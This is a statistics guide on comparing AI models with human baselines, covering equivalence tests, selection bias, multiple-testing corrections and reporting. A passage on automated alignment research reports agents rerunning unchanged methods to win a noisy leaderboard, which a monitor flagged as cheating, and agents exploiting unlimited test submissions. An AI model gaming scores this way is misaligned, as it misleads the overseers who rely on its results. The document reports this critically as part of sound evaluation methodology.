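*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test of whether a model is as good as human annotators. The test needs at least three human annotators. The evaluator sets one person aside and, for each item, measures how well that person's label and the model's label each agree with the remaining people's labels. The evaluator then calculates the percentage of items on which the model agreed with the others at least as well as the person did, and the percentage on which the person did at least as well as the model, counting ties in both.

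The evaluator then runs a non-inferiority test on the difference between the two percentages. The suggested margin is 20 percentage points when the model would replace experts, 15 for other skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money. The evaluator repeats the test for each person, adjusts the p-values, and accepts the model if it passes against at least half of the panel.

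Suppose that on 100 items the model and the person tie on 50, the person does better on 30, and the model does better on 20. Counting ties for both, the person scores 80% and the model 70%. The difference of 10 points has a standard error of 7.0 points, so a test against a 20-point margin gives p = 0.08. With 200 items and the same proportions, p = 0.02.

The test is practical because labelling more items is usually easier than finding more experts. But it treats only the items as a sample, so with three annotators the result applies only to those three people, however many items they label. The margin for experts is also wide, reflecting what replacing them would save, so a model can pass while doing noticeably worse than they do.

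He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, used a different approach based on TOST. They replaced each member of a group of annotators in turn with GPT-4o mini, an older model, and measured how much the group's overall agreement changed. They set the margin from the difference in agreement between two separate groups of people. The model passed the equivalence test on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on judging whether political statements were true (p = 0.155).

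Basing the margin on how much groups of people differ is sensible, but here the resulting margin was very noisy. For the political statements, it averaged 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030 over ten repetitions. If two human groups happen to agree equally well, the margin is close to zero and almost no model can pass.

The p-values are a more serious problem. He and colleagues generated 300 bootstrap resamples of the items and appear to have used the number of resamples as the sample size in the test. This is pseudoreplication again, because drawing more resamples lowered p on the film ratings without adding any films or people. The groups were also large, with 43 people judging the political statements, so replacing one of them could barely change the overall agreement. Replacing a person with random labels lowered agreement only from 0.098 to 0.090, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement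 and 0 is chance. The random labels failed the test with p = 0.092, but came closer to passing than the model did. For that data set at least, we can learn little from the test about whether the model labels like a person.

### When large samples reject every model

Large samples cause the opposite problem for tests of difference. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used ten models to simulate the participants in 12 classic experiments from psychology and economics. The simulated samples were the same size as the original ones, which ranged from tens of people to more than 2,100. For every model, a test rejected the hypothesis that its effects were the same size as the human ones (p < 0.001).

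They explain that with so much data the test finds even small differences significant, so it gives every model the same result and cannot rank them. The differences here were also not small. On their measure of how closely effect sizes matched, the best model scored 0.265, while a perfect copy of the human population would have scored about 0.93. An equivalence test with a stated margin could have distinguished that model from a nearly perfect one.

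Liu and colleagues replaced the test with a score based on *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. If an effect and no effect are equally likely to begin with, a Bayes factor of 9 in favour of an effect makes its probability 9/10. For each experimental result, they calculated this probability from the human data and again from the model's data. They then combined the two into the probability that both show an effect or neither does. With 0.9 for people and 0.2 for a model, the score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. (The full version also separates positive from negative effects.)

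This score can rank models, but it cannot replace an equivalence test. A model can get the maximum score even if its effect is five times as large as people's, so Liu and colleagues report separately how closely the sizes of the effects match.

### Bayes factors and regions of practical equivalence

A Bayes factor can count in favour of the null hypothesis, which a p-value cannot. To calculate one for the invented data, the evaluator has to say how large the gap would probably be if there were one. Suppose it would come from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. Treating the standard error, SE, as exact:

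Bayes factor for a difference = √(SE²/(SE² + τ²)) × exp(½ × gap² × (1/SE² − 1/(SE² + τ²)))

With τ = 5 points, this is 0.30 × 3.29 = 0.97, so the data are almost equally probable with and without a difference. The square root gets smaller as τ grows, because a wide prior puts more probability on large gaps that did not occur, so a wide enough prior can make almost any data favour "no difference".

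To use a *region of practical equivalence*, the evaluator sets a margin, as for TOST, and calculates the probability that the true gap lies inside it, rather than asking whether the gap is exactly zero. The table uses a margin of 3 points and the same priors.

| Prior standard deviation of the gap, τ | Bayes factor for a difference | Probability of a gap under 3 points, before the data | After the data |
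| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 1.4 | 87% | 88% |
| 5 points | 0.97 | 45% | 69% |
| 10 points | 0.55 | 24% | 64% |

A wider prior moves the Bayes factor towards "no difference" but lowers the probability that the gap is small. None of these Bayes factors is strong evidence, since a common convention treats anything between 1/3 and 3 as weak. Even if the model and the participants had tied exactly, the Bayes factor would have been only 1.6 to 1 in favour of "no difference" with τ = 2, or 3.4 to 1 with τ = 5.

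Liu and colleagues checked their priors by varying the width from 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Their scores average over many results, some from large samples, so a single comparison of eight people with five model runs may be more sensitive to the choice of prior.

For a yes-or-no decision, the psychologist John Kruschke recommends accepting equivalence only if the whole 95% Bayesian interval lies inside the region. With τ = 2 that interval runs from −0.8 to 4.0 points, and with the wider priors it extends past 5. The result is "undecided" in every row, as with TOST. Reporting only the 88% from the top row would make the evidence for equivalence look strong, but the prior alone had already put the probability at 87%.

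## Avoiding distortion from picking winners and running many tests

The tests so far assume that the evaluator chose one comparison before seeing any scores. An evaluator who reports only the best of several runs, or the one significant result from twenty tests, will usually exaggerate the difference, even if every score is accurate.

### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose two attempts are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, each score having standard deviation s. The higher score exceeds the average of the two by half the difference between them. That difference has a standard deviation of √2 × s and, if the scores are normally distributed, an average size of 0.80 times that. On average, the higher score is therefore ½ × 0.80 × √2 × s, or about 0.56s, above the true average.

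A University of Washington table lists the expected maximum for small groups of normally distributed scores. For larger groups, John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an approximation for the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores. Half of that gap is the expected maximum:

expected best of n ≈ z((n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25)) standard deviations above the mean

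Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it.

| Equally good attempts | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 150 | 2.64 |

In the invented data, the runs have a standard deviation of 1.58 points, so the best of five should score about 1.8 points above the model's true average. The best run scored 16, and comparing it with the average participant gives the model a lead of 4.5 points instead of 2.5. The best of eight participants should score about 5.5 points above the human average, and recruiting eight more people would raise that by 1.3 points even if they were no more skilled on average. The best participant scored 18, and comparing that person with the average run puts people 4 points ahead. An evaluator could report either lead from the same thirteen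 scores.

If every run is equally good, the best run leads the others only by luck, but the best participant's lead also reflects skill. If lasting differences in skill made up half the variance in people's scores, the participant who scored 18 would average about 14.8 on further tests (the participants' mean of 11.5 plus half of the 6.5-point lead over it).

The same problem arises when an evaluator picks the best of several models, prompts or settings. If the true averages of the candidates have a standard deviation of d, the winner's score exceeds its own true average by about:

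overstatement ≈ expected best × s²/√(s² + d²)

With five candidates, this is 1.16s if all are equally good and 0.52s if d is twice s. The figures in the table are therefore the worst case.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes this "winner's curse" on public leaderboards. Among models with the same average performance, scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. It recommends showing how often each model would occupy each rank. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect of tuning a system on a benchmark and then reporting the winning version's score on the same data. Across 11 open-weight models, these scores were consistently too high. Adding a confidence interval didn't remove the bias, because the interval was centred on the inflated score.

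The simplest solution is to choose the winner with one set of runs and score it with another. An evaluator who picked the best of ten prompts could run the model five more times with that prompt and report only the new scores.

### When the best score is the right one to report

A best-of-five score is appropriate if the model's users will make five attempts and keep the best. For example, a programmer might generate five programs and keep the one that passes the most tests. The evaluator must choose among attempts the way the user would, without looking at the answer key, and include the cost of all five attempts.

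Each set of five attempts counts as one observation, so the invented data contain only one best-of-five score. The same data can give a rough estimate of the best-of-two score. The five runs form ten pairs, and the higher score in each pair averages 15.0, compared with 14 for a single run.

The best attempt is also the right one to report when a single success is enough to answer the question, such as whether a model can prove an open conjecture or get past a particular security control. The best participant is the right comparison for a claim that the model outscored everyone in the group. If an organisation would give the task to its best person, the evaluator should identify that person from earlier work and use their score on the new test.

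### Nine agents against two people

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 comparing automated researchers with human ones. The first was *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in April. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

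Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. A team of nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents shared findings and code, so they count as one observation, not nine. With one observation on each side, a significance test cannot show how another pair of people or another team of agents would have done.

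Selection affected the agents' score. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start a training run), kept the best model and used it to train the next generation.

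Luck alone could hardly explain a gap of 0.74, though. Even among 10,000 equally good attempts, the best would on average be less than 4 standard deviations above the mean. To produce that gap by luck, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 0.19, almost as large as the human score.

Tests on new data are better evidence. The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding data, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. The agents had developed both methods on chat data, so lucky chat scores can't explain the 0.94. The lower coding results suggest that the methods partly exploited features of particular data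 sets, which is a different problem from lucky scores.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain of half a point was within the noise. The summary calls the method tested the agents' "most effective method", but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, while the winning method scored 0.97. If the full report is right, the study doesn't show how the winning method would perform in production.

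The two sides also had different resources and somewhat different tasks. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the people's baseline code. The study is good evidence that this team of agents, with this much time and feedback, beat this baseline, but it provides little evidence about who would do better with equal time.

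### The best of 150 methods against 30 ideas

In the August study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, saw how each one scored on several benchmarks, and tried again. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

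The human baseline was 30 written ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea and never saw a result. The study team implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems.

Chen and colleagues give two main caveats. People couldn't improve their ideas after seeing results, so the researchers don't treat the comparison with the agents as direct. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is "biased upwards". Anthropic's summary page repeats the first caveat but not the second. It says Claude "outscored 28 human safety researchers", but no problem had more than seven human ideas.

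The page's chart makes the agents' lead look especially large, showing 85% for the agents and 20% for people on deception. The 85% is the average of the agents' best results from several searches, while the 20% is the average of six human ideas. Averaging several best results doesn't remove the upward bias in each. The best human idea closed 68% of the gap and the agents' best method in the main search closed 82%, so comparing best with best reduces the lead from 65 percentage points to 14.

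The table below shows how noisy the scores would have to be for luck alone to explain the agents' lead. The calculation assumes that every agent method was only as good as the best human idea, and divides the lead by the expected best from the formula above.

| Problem | Agent methods | Best agent method | Best human idea | Standard deviation needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 15% | 24 points |
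| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 10% | 22 points |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 68% | 5 points |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 12% | 5 points |

The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples each. If the untrained model scored 50% on one, the share of the gap closed would have a standard error of up to 7 points, or about 4 points when averaged over three such benchmarks. Variation between training runs would add to that. A standard deviation of 5 points is therefore plausible, but one above 20 is not. Selection can't explain the leads on prompt injection and jailbreaks, but it could explain much of the leads on deception and sycophancy. This is still a worst case because it assumes the methods were all equally good, and they clearly weren't, since scores rose during the search.

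Feedback probably mattered more than luck. The overall score is a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved. An agent could see the zero and fix the problem in its next attempt, but a person with one attempt could not. On the other three problems, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

The agents' methods also improved models on tests that played no part in the search. On a benchmark hidden from the agents, the top-scoring method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model. The study also used Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and scores it from 1 to 10, where lower is better. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The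 winners had little or no advantage over the mid-ranked methods in these audits. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached their limits. Another possible reason is that the winning scores were partly due to luck.

Some agents deliberately exploited the noise by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. A monitor flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were such reruns. One agent, in its reasoning, called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the reruns became a reported result.

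For someone who wants a good method, the best of 150 may still be the right figure. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips used for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. But a comparison of research skill needs more equal conditions. The evaluator could compare the human ideas with the agents' first proposals, made before the agents had seen any scores, or let people revise their ideas as often as the agents did. In either case, the evaluator could pick each side's winner on one set of benchmarks and compare the winners on another.

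### Many models against the same few people

Evaluators often compare several models with one group of participants. If those participants happen to be weaker than the population they represent, every model looks better than it should. In the invented data, people contribute 1.89 of the gap's squared standard error of 2.39, so if two models were tested this way, the errors in their leads over people would have a correlation of about 0.79.

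Suppose ten models are all exactly as good as people. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. With a shared human sample like this one, the chance is only about 18%, but false positives tend to occur together, averaging nearly three when there are any. A report that four models all beat people is therefore much weaker evidence than four separate studies would be. Testing more models doesn't make the human average any more precise, but error in that average cancels when the evaluator compares the models with each other.

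### Correcting for several tests

The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, capped at 1. Calling a difference significant only when its corrected p-value is 0.05 or less keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the tests share participants. Earlier, a second invented model led the same eight people by 3.5 points with p = 0.047, while the original model had p = 0.14. With two tests, the corrected p-values are 0.094 and 0.28, so neither lead is significant.

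The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* is less strict. It aims to keep the *false discovery rate* at or below 5%, which means that on average no more than 5% of the results it declares significant are false. This holds if the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain positive ways. The evaluator:

1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. multiplies each one by the number of tests and divides it by its rank;
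3. replaces any result that is larger than one further down the list with that smaller value.

*Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (Jung and Na, 2026) provides a real example. Jung and Na asked people and AI agents to talk to the same chatbot and rate it from 0 to 1 on 15 tasks. Each task had 32 agent judges but only 3 to 10 human raters. They used the Bonferroni correction. The table shows the eight smallest p-values, and its last column was calculated for this report.

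| Task | Human raters | People's mean | Agents' mean | p | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping, creative | 4 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Health, information | 6 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Developer, how-to | 6 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Business software, troubleshooting | 6 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.024 | 0.36 | 0.090 |
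| Business software, information | 10 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.035 | 0.53 | 0.098 |
| Shopping, how-to | 6 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.039 | 0.59 | 0.098 |
| Health, how-to | 3 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.063 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Developer, information | 3 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.068 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Six differences are significant before correction and two after, whichever method is used. The third row shows the last step of Benjamini–Hochberg. The row's own value is 0.020 × 15/3 = 0.100, but the row below gives 0.024 × 15/4 = 0.090, so both rows get 0.090.

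The largest gap is in the last row, where people's average was 0.21 below the agents'. That row has only three human raters, and the gap isn't significant even before correction. When nearly all the uncertainty comes from three people, Welch's test has about 2 degrees of freedom. A gap must then be 4.3 standard errors from zero to reach p < 0.05. To stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests, it must be about 17 standard errors from zero, which is close to impossible with ratings between 0 and 1.

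The smallest p-value is also somewhat suspect. With the published effect size of 1.16 standard deviations, four people and 32 agents, Student's t-test would give about 0.04 instead of 0.0003. The four people probably gave very similar ratings, which makes the standard error small if the test doesn't pool the two groups' variances. Four people can easily agree by chance, so when an evaluator runs many tests on tiny groups, the results that remain significant after correction will often be those where the spread happened to be small.

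Jung and Na also report that 13 of the 15 tasks show no significant difference after correction. This is weak evidence that people and agents agree, because correction makes any difference harder to detect. They therefore add an equivalence test across the 15 tasks. A person's rating differed from an agent's by 0.188 on average, and two people's ratings differed by 0.201. The 90% interval for the difference between these averages was −0.038 to 0.012, inside a margin of 0.05 in either direction. Agents therefore disagree with people about as much as people disagree with each other, but the average ratings of the two groups may still differ. Agents' ratings varied less than people's, which reduces the average difference between a person's rating and an agent's and can hide a consistent tendency for agents to rate a task too high or too low.

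### When no result can survive correction

Rank and permutation tests have a smallest attainable p-value, and the Bonferroni correction multiplies it by the number of tests. The table shows the most tests an evaluator can run with a perfect result still passing the correction. This limit is 0.05 divided by the smallest attainable p-value, rounded down.

| Scores on each side | Smallest two-sided p-value | Most tests with Bonferroni |
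| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 against 4 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 against 5 | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 6 against 6 | 0.0022 | 23 |
| 5 against 8 | 0.0016 | 32 |
| 8 against 8 | 0.00016 | 321 |

The study by Doria and colleagues that compared models with skilled reverse engineers shows how this works with Benjamini–Hochberg. In a separate experiment without people, they gave nine models the whole program at once instead of having them explore it with tools. They tested each model on five versions of the code for each of two programs, which made 90 comparisons. Each comparison used five new runs and five original ones, so the smallest possible p-value was 2/252 = 0.0079.

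Fifteen of the 90 comparisons were significant after correction, all with the same adjusted p-value of 0.0476. In each of them, every new run scored higher than every original run, or every new run scored lower. Fifteen results tied at the minimum all take the adjusted value for rank 15:

0.0079365 × 90/15 = 0.0476

With only fourteen such results, the adjusted value would have been 0.0079365 × 90/14 = 0.051, and none would have been significant. A different score on one run in one of these comparisons could have made all fifteen non-significant. A single perfect result would have had an adjusted p-value of 0.71. Whether one model's improvement counted as significant therefore depended on how other models did.

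The smaller experiment in which the tools returned original source code had 18 such comparisons, and none was significant after correction. Two perfect results would not have been significant on their own, because their adjusted p-value would have been 0.0079 × 18/2 = 0.071. The lack of significant results is therefore weak evidence that source code made no difference to a particular model. A test that combined all nine models could detect a smaller effect. It shuffled the labels within each model's ten runs and averaged the changes, which gives far more than 252 possible arrangements. On one program, source code raised the average score by 0.80 points out of seven, with an adjusted p-value of 0.012.

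Small groups are less of a problem when there are few tests. To compare how models and people moved through programs, Doria and colleagues averaged the runs of each of three models and compared the three averages with ten people. There are 286 ways to choose three of the thirteen. Because the groups differ in size, the smallest possible p-value is 1/286, or 0.0035. They planned eight tests, and four reached an adjusted p-value of 0.0070, which is 0.0035 × 8/4. The three models jumped between unconnected parts of the program much more often than people did and returned to earlier code much less often. Even if only one of the eight tests had reached the minimum, its adjusted p-value would have been 0.028.

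An evaluator with a few runs per model should therefore calculate the smallest possible adjusted p-value before collecting data. If it is above 0.05, the evaluator can add runs, do fewer tests or plan a single test that combines the models. For 90 separate comparisons with a Bonferroni correction, each side would need at least eight runs.

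## Reporting the result

Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and write in their plain-language summary that most comparisons between AI systems and people "aren't very trustworthy". Many of the studies tested too few people, or gave people and AI systems effectively different tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) also cites the review on two other problems, convenience samples (whoever was easiest to recruit) and missing estimates of uncertainty. An evaluator can add those estimates without collecting new data.

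In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting AI developers' safety tests in chemistry and biology. Much of its guidance on human baselines draws on Wei and colleagues. Ideally, a power calculation should determine the number of participants. The report should define any group it calls "experts", give the uncertainty of both the human and model scores, and disclose any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the model.

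*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025, which were published before the standard existed. All three reports included a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without labelled confidence intervals.

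Cost is a good reason to have few participants, but describing them adds very little to the cost. McCaslin and colleagues even accept a report with no human baseline if it explains why, ideally with a rough estimate of the cost, and gives another point of comparison. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how language researchers report people's judgements of generated text, argues that details such as recruitment can be given briefly.

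Strict rules also needn't stop small studies from being published. The *British Journal of Pharmacology* made its design and analysis rules mandatory in 2015 because advice alone hadn't worked. One rule allows comparative statistics only for groups of at least five. *Planning experiments* (Curtis, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13% and 27% of papers met this rule in two samples from 2014, compared with 83% to 100% in four samples from 2021. The journal still published 330 to 340 papers a year from 2018 to 2021.

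### What to publish

| Publish | What a reader can check |
| --- | --- |
| Every participant's score and every run's score | Whether other tests agree, and whether one or two people produce the gap |
| Numbers of participants and runs, and how the evaluator chose them | Whether the study stopped when the result looked good |
| Recruitment and qualifications of the participants | Which people the human average describes |
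| Model version, settings and prompt, and how the evaluator chose them | Whether the score comes from an ordinary set-up or the best of many |
| Exclusions, with the rule and when the evaluator adopted it | Whether dropping certain scores created the gap |
| Time, tools, instructions and pay | Whether both sides did the same task, and whether people had a reason to try |
| Unit of analysis | Whether the test treated repeated answers as independent |
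| Difference in the task's own units, with its 95% interval | How large or small the true difference could be |
| Exact p-value, name of the test, and whether it was one- or two-sided | Whether the p-value matches the scores and survives a correction |
| Any margin, and when the evaluator set it | Whether the margin was chosen to fit the result |
| Every comparison made, including abandoned ones | How many chances the study had to find something |

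Excluding participants or runs can easily change the result of a small study. In the invented data, leaving out the participant who scored 18 would raise the model's lead from 2.5 to 3.4 points and lower the p-value from 0.14 to 0.03. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, asks researchers to state how many outliers they removed and by what rule. Curtis and colleagues allow statistical methods for finding outliers only in data sets with more than 12 values, so the five runs and the eight participants are both too few.

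Participants' time and pay matter because unmotivated people make a model look better. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) gave five computer-science students and a range of models the same detective cases. They paid the students by the hour and doubled the pay of the top scorer on each case. Students who took longer tended to score higher, and Leelawat and Griffin acknowledge that the bonus may have discouraged those who saw little chance of winning. Readers can account for this only because the paper reports the pay and times.

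Small differences in the task can matter just as much. Reed and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with published expert scores. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier format and 44% on the harder one, though the questions also differed slightly. Comparing scores across the two formats could therefore overstate the model's performance relative to the experts by many points.

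Lazic recommends reporting the number of independent samples separately from the number of observations. For the invented data, that would be "8 participants (160 answers) and 5 runs (100 answers)".

A paper should report a confidence interval with each p-value, because results with the same p-value can differ widely in precision. Motulsky describes two simulated experiments that both have p = 0.6. The interval for the difference runs from a 3% decrease to a 5% increase in one, and from an 18% decrease to a 28% increase in the other. The paper should still give the exact p-value, because a reader who sees only "p < 0.05" can't correct it for multiple tests.

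### Plot every score

With so few scores, a plot can show all of them. Here, diamonds mark the three participants who do this kind of work for a living.

| Score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | ● | | ● | ● | | ● | ◆ | ● | | ◆ | | | ◆ |
| Model runs | | | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |

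A bar chart of the two averages would hide the difference in spread, the overlap between the groups and where the professionals fall.

Error bars help only if the caption explains them. They can show any of several quantities, which give very different impressions of the same data:

| What the error bars show | Participants | Model runs | Do the bars overlap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 7.6 to 15.4 | 12.4 to 15.6 | Yes |
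| Mean ± standard error | 10.1 to 12.9 | 13.3 to 14.7 | No |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.2 to 14.8 | 12.0 to 16.0 | Yes |

*Error bars* explains that a gap between bars doesn't guarantee a significant difference and an overlap doesn't rule one out. An evaluator who wanted the model's lead to look convincing could choose standard errors and leave the bars unlabelled. Many readers would take the gap between the bars as a sign of a significant difference, although p = 0.14. The second invented model's 95% interval, 13.0 to 17.0, overlaps the participants' interval, yet p = 0.047.

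The meaning of a standard error bar also depends on the sample size. In large samples, the mean plus or minus one standard error is a 68% confidence interval, but Motulsky notes that with three scores it is only a 58% interval. In *Error bars in experimental biology*, Cumming, Fidler and Vaux (2007) say every caption should state what the bars show and how many independent results they summarise. With about three results per group, they recommend plotting the individual points without error bars or statistics.

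Biologists rarely followed this advice. Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues (*Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, 2015) reviewed 703 physiology papers and found bar charts in 86% of them but plots of individual points in only 13%. In three quarters of the papers, the smallest group in any figure had between two and six observations. Weissgerber and colleagues also constructed four data sets that produce nearly the same bar chart. In the first, the groups differ slightly throughout. In the second, a single outlier creates the difference. In the third, the scores may fall into two clusters, and in the fourth, one group has only three observations. In a human baseline, two clusters might mean that some participants misunderstood the instructions, which would be a reason to check the test before comparing averages.

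### Effect sizes from a few runs

Cohen's d, which Conde and colleagues recommend reporting alongside Welch's test when runs are few, is as uncertain as the test result. Suppose two agents are equally good and each makes three runs, the number Conde and colleagues used in their experiments. If scores are normally distributed, d will reach 0.8, the usual cut-off for a "large" effect, in either direction 38% of the time. Even with five runs each, this happens 24% of the time. When three runs per agent give a d of 1, the 95% interval is about −0.8 to 2.7.

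With few runs, Cohen's d is unreliable partly because its denominator, the pooled standard deviation, is hard to estimate. With three runs per agent, the estimate is less than half the true value about 9% of the time, which more than doubles d. The raw difference avoids this error, so a report should give it first. If the report also gives d, it should include an interval for d and say which standard deviation it uses.

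### Matching the words to the evidence

The examples below assume a 20-item test and a margin of 2 points.

| Evidence | Suitable wording | Wording to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear difference: the 95% interval excludes zero | "The model averaged 4.0 points more than the participants (95% interval 1.0 to 7.0)." | "Superhuman"; "better than experts", if few participants were experts |
| Non-inferior: the 90% interval lies above minus the margin | "The model's average was not 2 points or more below people's, the margin we set in advance (90% interval −0.3 to 5.3)." | "Equal to people" |
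| Equivalent: the 90% interval lies inside the margin in both directions | "The averages differed by less than 2 points, the margin we set in advance (90% interval −1.2 to 0.9)." | "Identical"; "reasons like a person" |
| Inconclusive: the 95% interval includes zero, and the 90% interval extends past the margin on both sides | "We can't tell whether the model is better or worse than people like these (difference 0.5 points, 95% interval −4.0 to 5.0)." | "Comparable"; "a trend towards better performance" |
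| Purely descriptive: for example, one run or two participants | "In one run, the model scored 14. The two participants scored 9 and 15." | "Outperforms people"; any percentile |

A result can need more than one of these descriptions. For example, the invented model is non-inferior at a 2-point margin, but the data are not enough to show whether it is better than people. It also helps to report results in the past tense, as in "scored higher", because "outperforms" suggests that the same would happen with other people and other runs.

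Researchers often avoid calling a result "inconclusive". Motulsky cites a list of 468 phrases from published papers, such as "approaching significance", that make non-significant results sound more interesting. He would drop the word "significant" from scientific papers altogether, because readers often take it to mean "important". A report on a small comparison can follow that advice without losing information if it gives the exact p-value.

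Leelawat and Griffin's paper shows how a conclusion can become stronger as it is restated. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-5 averaged 2.10 over five runs, while the students averaged 1.43. The paper estimates that GPT-5 is at the 98th percentile of people and, more cautiously, at the 86th percentile or higher with 95% confidence. But the list of key results says that it performed at "expert (top 5%)" level, where "expert" means the 95th percentile of a distribution estimated from five undergraduates. An older model, GPT-4.1, averaged 1.45, and its interval ran from the 0th percentile to the 91st. The key results describe it as performing at "average human level", although the result is inconclusive.

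Leelawat and Griffin published every student's score, so readers can check these claims. The published percentiles match a standard deviation calculated by dividing by five instead of four, which probably understates how much people's scores vary. The Crawford–Howell test puts GPT-5 at about the 92nd percentile instead of the 98th. For this set of cases, Welch's 95% interval for the model's lead over the average student is 0.24 to 1.10 points for GPT-5 and −0.41 to 0.45 for GPT-4.1. The data therefore support the claim that GPT-5 scored higher on average than students like these, but not the claim that GPT-4.1 matched them.

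*HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate individual people's reasoning, handles a similar situation more carefully. On one of its two tasks, every model's interval lies entirely below the human interval, and the paper reports a gap. On the other, some intervals overlap, and the paper says only "we do not claim separation there", without claiming equality. It also notes that its human interval measures how consistent 13 people were with their own earlier answers, so it isn't the same kind of interval as the models'.

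### A results paragraph for the invented data

With some invented details about recruitment and test conditions, the full result fits in one paragraph:

> Eight people and one model took the same 20-item test. The participants were the first eight volunteers from one company, and three of them do this kind of work for a living. Each had an hour, a calculator and no internet access, and received $60. The model had a calculator and took the test five times at its default settings, each time in a new conversation. Before collecting any scores, we fixed the sample sizes, the two tests below and a non-inferiority margin of 2 points. We excluded no participants or runs. The participants scored 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 15 and 18 (mean 11.5, standard deviation 3.9). The model scored 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 (mean 14.0, standard deviation 1.6). Counting each participant and each run as one observation, the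 model averaged 2.5 points more (95% interval −0.9 to 5.9; two-sided Welch's t-test, t = 1.62, 10 degrees of freedom, p = 0.14). We cannot tell from these data whether the model scores higher on average than people like these, but the data are evidence against a deficit of 2 points or more (one-sided p = 0.008; 90% interval −0.3 to 5.3). The results apply to these 20 questions. We made no other comparisons.

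The same data could easily have produced much worse sentences.

**"The model performs on par with experts"** leaves out who the experts were and how close the scores had to be. It also leaves out the uncertainty, which is large because only three professionals took part. A better version would be: "The model averaged 14.0 and the three professionals averaged 15.0. The difference is too uncertain to show whether the model matches such professionals (95% interval for model minus professionals, −7.4 to 5.4 points)."

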